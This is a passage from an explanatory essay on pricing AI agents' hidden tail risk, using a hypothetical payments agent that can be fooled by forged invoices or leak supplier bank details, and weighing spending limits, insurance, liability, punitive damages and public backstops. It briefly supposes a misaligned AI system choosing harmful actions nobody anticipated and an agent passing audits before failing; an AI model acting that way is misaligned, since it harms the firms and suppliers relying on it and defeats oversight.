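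Demanding proof of safety would be worse for everyone, since it would take about 62 years without an incident to show that T's monthly risk is below 0.4%. The limit lets the firm start now, and it reduces the startup's deposit to $100,000 per customer and the interest to $10,000 a year. The firm pays another $120,000 a year for the approver but still gains $5,000 a month more than it would with S, before fees. Limits on possible loss are therefore a better first demand than large penalties or long trials, particularly for a buyer that wants small vendors to compete.

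That calculation assumes the approver catches every forgery above the limit. If she misses a fifth of the forged money, the average loss when T fails is $1.4 million and the expected loss is $14,000 a month. T is then worth $96,000 a month, less than S. She has to catch about 89% of the forged money above the limit for T to match S, which is hard for someone who spends most months approving honest bills. The firm can measure how well she does this by planting forgeries among the payments she reviews.

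A spending limit also can't prevent harms that T causes without making a payment. If T leaks the suppliers' bank details, a single message can do all the damage. To prevent that, the firm would have to restrict which records T can read and where it can send them. The suppliers have the strongest reason to insist on this, but they aren't parties to the contract. Saeri and colleagues call it a form of moral hazard when the people most exposed to a risk aren't the ones best placed to reduce it. The firm and the vendor could promise in the contract to compensate suppliers directly, but they have little reason to do so unless the suppliers demand it or the law requires it.

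## Can insurance and liability make the hidden loss visible in the price?

Insurance could put Agent T's hidden loss into the firm's monthly accounts before it happens. If the premium just covers the expected loss of $50,000 a month, T saves $70,000 every month after paying for the insurance and ranks behind Agent S. A manager who picks whichever agent had the better year will then pick S, even without knowing that forged invoices exist, as long as someone else, such as the insurer, knows the risk.

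The firm can learn from a quote without buying the policy. A real quote will exceed the fair premium because the insurer has to cover its staff and wants a profit. If the insurer pays out 65 cents in claims for every dollar of premium, it will quote about $77,000 for T. A firm that took this quote at face value would be too cautious. It would reject T whenever T's monthly risk was above 0.26%, although T is the better choice up to 0.4%. A firm that knows the insurer's payout rate can correct for this by multiplying the quote by 0.65.

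### What the insurer can see

An insurer that looks only at the firm's clean record knows no more about the risk than the firm does, but it can also pool the records of many clients. If copies of T fail independently, an insurer with 100 clients using T would pay about 12 claims in the first year. From that count, it could estimate the monthly risk at roughly 0.4% to 1.6%, allowing for chance. A single firm would need decades to estimate the risk that closely.

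This works only if the insurer records which agent each client uses and charges accordingly, and often it does neither. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, technology companies can buy standard professional liability cover at a price based on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, with no evaluation of how the model behaves. A firm would pay the same for such a policy with either agent, so T would still look $20,000 a month better. If all 100 firms had such a policy and chose the agent that looked better in their own accounts, they would all move to T. The premium would rise to $50,000, leaving each firm with $70,000 a month instead of the $100,000 it could have had with S.

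Firms that know S is safe might drop the insurance instead, which would leave the insurer with the T users. This is adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, expects it to be a problem for generative AI. In its survey of businesses, firms that had already had serious AI incidents tended to report more interest in cover, which hints at adverse selection. But those firms may have learned from experience and be no riskier than the rest.

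Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine, writing in the Geneva Association's report, adds that insurers can often judge a company's exposure to hackers from public data but can't see most of its AI from outside. Some newer insurers therefore inspect the AI themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which raised $15 million in 2025, combines insurance with audits and certification. Armilla requires continuing assessments of a client's model. Testudo's representative, by contrast, told S&P Global that it can quote within an hour from "high-level factors" about the model's provider, the model's use and the client's business. Those factors may be enough to distinguish a chatbot from a payments agent, but probably not to distinguish S from T.

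An insurer has a better reason to inspect carefully than the auditors in Gujarat did, because it pays the claim if it misses something. But its inspectors face the same difficulty as every other tester of T, because an agent can pass many audits before it meets a forgery that fools it.

Insurance could help most with the gradual removal of safeguards. With the $500,000 limit on unapproved payments and an approver who catches everything above it, T's fair premium is $5,000 a month. A manager who dismissed the approver to save $10,000 would raise the premium by $45,000. This works only if the insurer checks that the approver is still there. Without that check, insurance creates moral hazard, because the insurer now bears the loss and the firm has even less reason to keep her than it did without insurance.

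### When every client claims at once

The calculation changes if all copies of T fail together. The insurer collects $5 million a month from its 100 clients, probably pays nothing for five years, and then owes $500 million at once.

The expected loss per client is still $50,000 a month, but the insurer must hold a much larger reserve. If failures were independent, $25 million would cover the claims in more than 99.9% of months. With shared failures, the insurer needs the full $500 million. If investors want a 10% annual return on the reserve, the larger one adds about $42,000 a month to each client's premium, while the smaller one would add about $2,000. Even a well-informed insurer might therefore charge $92,000 a month for T, or refuse to cover it. As with the options in the carry trade, a buyer can't tell from a high price alone why protection is expensive.

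In Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, the insurance broker Aon likewise distinguishes a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, which insurers could absorb, from a thousand losses at once.

Insurers cap payouts to limit their own losses, so the premium leaves out any loss above the cap. If the policy pays at most $2 million, T's fair premium is $20,000, which exactly cancels its advantage over S. With any lower cap, T looks better than S, and the firm bears the uninsured part of the loss without seeing it in any monthly bill.

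### What insurers offered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Most standard business policies did not mention AI, so they may cover some of the losses it causes. This can lead a firm to make a worse choice of agent than it would with no insurance. A policy that covers T's loss at no extra charge lets the firm keep all $120,000 a month while the insurer bears the $50,000 expected loss.

Insurers have begun to close this gap, mainly by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal (2026), they remove coverage for various combinations of bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from business liability policies. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition covering any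 trained model that can "create content or responses", which would include nearly every agent built on a language model. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and the managers of benefit plans.

Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators to let them exclude AI damages from general liability policies. Regulators approved more than 80% of such requests, according to a report by The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. The approval rate doesn't show how many policies contain the exclusions. In July 2026 a Verisk vice president who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Some British insurers are instead adding wording that explicitly covers AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle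 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

The exclusions matter less for Agent T than the headlines suggest. General liability insurance pays for harm to other people, but money sent to a forger is the firm's own loss, which belongs under crime or cyber insurance. The insurer Chubb takes this view of a similar case in *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, where a payroll fraud that uses a faked voice "is still a crime loss". Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, likewise argues that cyber or property policies may cover business interruptions involving AI. But crime policies commonly set a much lower cap for payments that an employee was tricked into making, and it isn't clear whether an AI agent counts as an employee.

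A few specialists sell policies just for AI. Armilla AI (2026) announced liability limits of up to $25 million per organization, and Testudo's limit is $9.25 million per client (FinTech Global, *Testudo expands AI liability capacity to $9.25m*). Munich Re sells performance warranties for AI called aiSure. The Armilla and Testudo limits are high enough for a $5 million claim but not a $50 million one. Insurers seldom publish prices for this cover, and Insurance Thought Leadership calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability policies "immaterial". A buyer choosing between S and T today may struggle to get two quotes that reflect the difference between them.

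The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurance has become the main practical regulator of AI in the United States and is "regulating by withdrawal". That seems too strong while nobody knows how many policies contain the exclusions, but it identifies a real weakness in them. An exclusion returns the loss to the firm, which is better than silent cover, but it treats S and T alike and so doesn't show which is safer.

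### Pricing a disaster that nobody has seen

An insurer with no past claims needs another way to estimate a tail risk. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and that experienced insurance underwriters put numbers on them.

The idea comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury has asked insurers to imagine a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT and a stated amount of radioactive cesium exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta, and the wind carrying the cesium about ten kilometers northeast. Nothing like this has happened, but the scenario is specific enough for an insurer to look up which buildings and workers it covers there and add up the claims.

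In the AI version, an agency writes one such story and the underwriters estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. Meanwhile they update their estimates for disasters that have actually occurred. The agency adds the two together, publishes the story and the new total, and starts another round. The estimate of expected loss is

(rate × average cost of observed disasters) + (rate × average cost of imagined disasters).

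Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and notices only a fraction π of the imagined risk. That analyst's estimate is too low by

(1 − π) × (rate × average cost of imagined disasters).

Agent T has a clean record, so the first term is zero and the whole $50,000 comes from the second. An analyst who notices a fifth of that will estimate the expected loss at $10,000 and choose T. The analyst will choose S only if they notice more than 40%.

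This result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates, not against the truth, and assumes the underwriters' errors about costs average out to zero. Carpenter and colleagues recognize that frightening stories could inflate the estimates. They respond by keeping the writers and the underwriters separate, so that the underwriters can assign a very low probability to a vivid story.

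That may not be enough, because people find it hard to say that something is impossible. Suppose the writers produce fifty disasters for Agent S, and the underwriters give each a 0.01% monthly chance of costing $5 million. That adds $25,000 a month to their estimate of S's expected loss, even if none of the fifty could happen. If the only story anyone wrote about T was the one about forged invoices, S's lead would shrink to $5,000, so the comparison is meaningful only if both agents get equal scrutiny.

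The model also treats disasters as independent, although Carpenter and colleagues say that real ones are likely to cluster. They add that writers tend to imagine events that resemble the past, and that a misaligned AI system might choose harmful actions nobody had described. The paper doesn't estimate any AI losses, so it is best read as a proposal worth trying. A firm could try it cheaply on a small scale by asking its payments clerks how they would use Agent T to steal from it, then asking an underwriter who had not met them what each method might cost.

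A loss scenario is of little use for pricing without a probability. AIUC and Aon's Kevin Kalinich described a severe AI event with about $100 billion in direct losses, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that this is a scenario, not a forecast. Fair premiums for such an event would total $1 billion a year if it happened once in a hundred years on average, but $100 million a year if it happened once in a thousand. AIUC also sells insurance against AI failures, which is a reason to be careful with its choice of scenario.

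### Do share prices reflect AI tail risk?

Investors have a reason to pay less for a company that might suffer a disaster, so its share price could reflect a risk that its accounts don't show. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this effect in the US stock market after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. They expected the release to make investors think harder about both AI's benefits and its dangers, such as data breaches and discrimination lawsuits.

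The study measured how well companies managed such dangers by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from before the release. It excluded technology companies to focus on firms that use AI rather than make it. From the day before the release to ten trading days after it, shares in the worst-rated fifth of companies returned 2.9 percentage points less than their usual relationship with the market would predict, while shares in the best-rated fifth returned about 1 point more.

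Poor ratings mattered mostly for companies with high AI exposure, and the social part of the rating, especially data privacy, explained more than the environmental or governance parts. Analysts didn't revise their profit forecasts differently for badly rated and better-rated companies. But options that pay out after a very large fall in the share price became relatively more expensive for the badly rated ones. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors hadn't lowered their profit expectations but wanted more compensation for tail risk.

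A second test used share returns over the three days around the sudden removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Investors learned little from that event about what AI could do, but it drew attention to how AI is governed. Badly rated companies again did worse.

The evidence is suggestive but indirect. An ESG rating covers much more than AI, although companies with better ratings later had fewer cyberattacks and data breaches. ChatGPT was also released on the day that the head of the Federal Reserve signaled smaller interest-rate rises and US shares jumped by about 3%. Ceccarelli and Wang adjust for how strongly each company's shares follow the market, which should remove most of the effect of that jump but perhaps not all. The change in option prices was also not significantly larger for companies with more exposure to AI, although one would expect it to be if AI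 were the cause. Ceccarelli and Wang attribute this partly to a smaller sample and noisier data.

Their last test is the hardest to interpret. An investor who bought the worst-rated companies with high AI exposure at the start of 2023, and bet against the best-rated ones, would have made about 55% by the end of 2024. The same strategy among companies with little AI exposure would have made about 16%. Ceccarelli and Wang see the difference as a reward for bearing tail risk, but admit that the statistics aren't strong enough to establish a new risk factor. The difference could also have arisen if investors ignored the risk and no disaster happened in those two years, or if there was no risk and those companies just did well.

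None of this would help a buyer choose between S and T. T's expected loss is $600,000 a year, which is too small to detect in the share price of a company worth $10 billion. Investors also can't price a flaw they don't know about.

### Losses that the firm doesn't have to pay

Insurance puts a price only on losses that the buyer would otherwise bear. Suppose again that T's failure leaks the suppliers' bank details and costs the suppliers $5 million. If the suppliers can't make the firm pay, the firm has no loss of its own to insure from the leak. Liability law has to move the loss to the firm or the vendor before insurance can make it visible in the price.

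Even then, limited liability can weaken the incentive to choose S. A company's owners can normally lose no more than they invested, and the company can't pay more than it has. If the firm is worth $20 million and must compensate its suppliers in full, it should choose S. If it is worth only $1.5 million, its expected payment is $15,000 a month, less than the extra $20,000 that T saves, so it should choose T and risk bankruptcy. The threshold is $2 million, as it was for the capped insurance policy. Lawyers call a company below such a threshold "judgment-proof". A larger company can sometimes limit its liability in the same way by running the risky business through a small subsidiary.

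Correlated failure makes this worse. Suppose a vendor is worth $30 million, including its future profits, and earns an extra $4,000 a month from each of 100 customers by selling T instead of S. Suppose also that the law makes it pay for every loss. If the losses are independent, it will face about one $5 million claim a month and be bankrupt within a year, so it has a strong reason to sell S. If all copies fail together, it faces a 1% monthly chance of losing its entire $30 million. That averages $300,000 a month, less than the extra $400,000 it earns, so it will sell T. The expected harm is $5 million a month in both cases.

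### Strict liability

Under ordinary negligence law, the suppliers would have to show that someone had been careless. That is difficult when the developer, the vendor and the firm all say they did not know about the flaw. If the suppliers could prove carelessness in only one case in five, the firm's expected payment would be $10,000 a month and it would choose T. Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless, which would raise the expected payment to the full $50,000.

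According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, strict liability does not currently apply, in general, to companies that deploy AI. A European Union directive extends strict liability for defective products to software that goes on sale after December 9, 2026. But only individuals can claim under it, for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data, so suppliers that are companies could not use it to recover lost money.

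Critics object that strict liability charges a company for all the harm it does but doesn't pay it for all the good. Suppose T also pays suppliers faster than S does, which is worth $40,000 a month to them. T would then leave everyone, taken as a whole, $10,000 a month better off than S would, but a firm that had to pay for every leak would choose S. It also isn't clear who should pay. In testimony to the US Senate, Kalinich (2025) asked whether an agent's mistake is the responsibility of the software developer, the company that enabled it or the person who set its parameters. For Agent T, the party that should pay is probably whoever can restore the telephone check most cheaply, which is the vendor if it removed the check and the firm if it switched the check off.

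### Extra damages for near misses

Even under strict liability, a company can't pay damages with money it doesn't have. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger harm that nobody could have paid for. The company would then pay for the tail risk before a catastrophe happens, while it still has the money.

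Suppose T causes a small leak in 4% of months, which costs the suppliers $100,000, and a large one in 1%, which costs them $5 million. The firm can pay only $1.5 million of the large loss. The unpaid $3.5 million averages $35,000 a month. A court could recover that amount by adding $875,000 to the damages for each small leak. The firm's expected payments would then rise from $19,000 a month to $54,000, which equals the full expected harm, and the firm would switch to S.

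But the court would need to know the 1% and the $5 million. If the court could get those figures, so could the firm, the insurer and the regulator. A jury that has just heard about one leak may guess much too high, and a company facing an $875,000 penalty for a small leak has a strong reason to conceal it. A close call in which nobody is hurt, such as a clerk stopping a forged payment, wouldn't reach a court. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The ratio here is 8.75, but for a disaster costing billions it could be in the thousands, so Weil's proposal might need new legislation where it matters most.

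### Compulsory insurance and public backstops

A law could instead require anyone who uses an agent like T to insure against harm it might do to others, as most countries do for drivers. This deals with limited liability, because a firm worth $1.5 million would have to pay the same $50,000 premium as a firm worth $20 million. The law would need to set a high minimum for cover. If it required only $1 million, T's fair premium would be $10,000 and a small firm would still choose T. Insurers would also have to charge different prices for S and T, or every firm would have the same reason to choose T as under a flat premium.

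Critics of compulsory insurance usually argue that it would amount to a ban if insurers refused to cover AI agents, and that high premiums would hurt small companies most. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) also draws a discouraging lesson from cybersecurity.

Governments can keep insurers in the market by promising to pay the largest losses. CSIS proposes a federal backstop for AI modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. That law makes operators of American nuclear plants buy private insurance and share any accident costs above that coverage, up to a cap on what the industry has to pay. Under the US terrorism insurance program, by contrast, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a certain level. It charges nothing in advance, though it can recover some of the money later through a surcharge on policyholders in general.

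A free government backstop can bring back the original problem. Suppose the government pays all losses above $100 million when the 100 copies of T fail together. The insurers' share is at most $1 million per firm, so the fair premium falls to $10,000. T then saves $110,000 a month after insurance and is again a better deal for firms than S, while taxpayers bear an expected loss of $4 million a month. In Kupiec's model, the bank with free deposit insurance cut back on risk control for the same reason.

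The government could avoid this by charging $40,000 a month for each T user and nothing for each S user, but it would need to know the odds that the insurers couldn't work out. Making the insurers bear more of the loss would be simpler. If they had to pay the first $300 million, T's fair premium would be $30,000 and S would be ahead by $10,000 a month. With that much at stake, the insurers would also have a strong reason to insist on the $500,000 payment limit.
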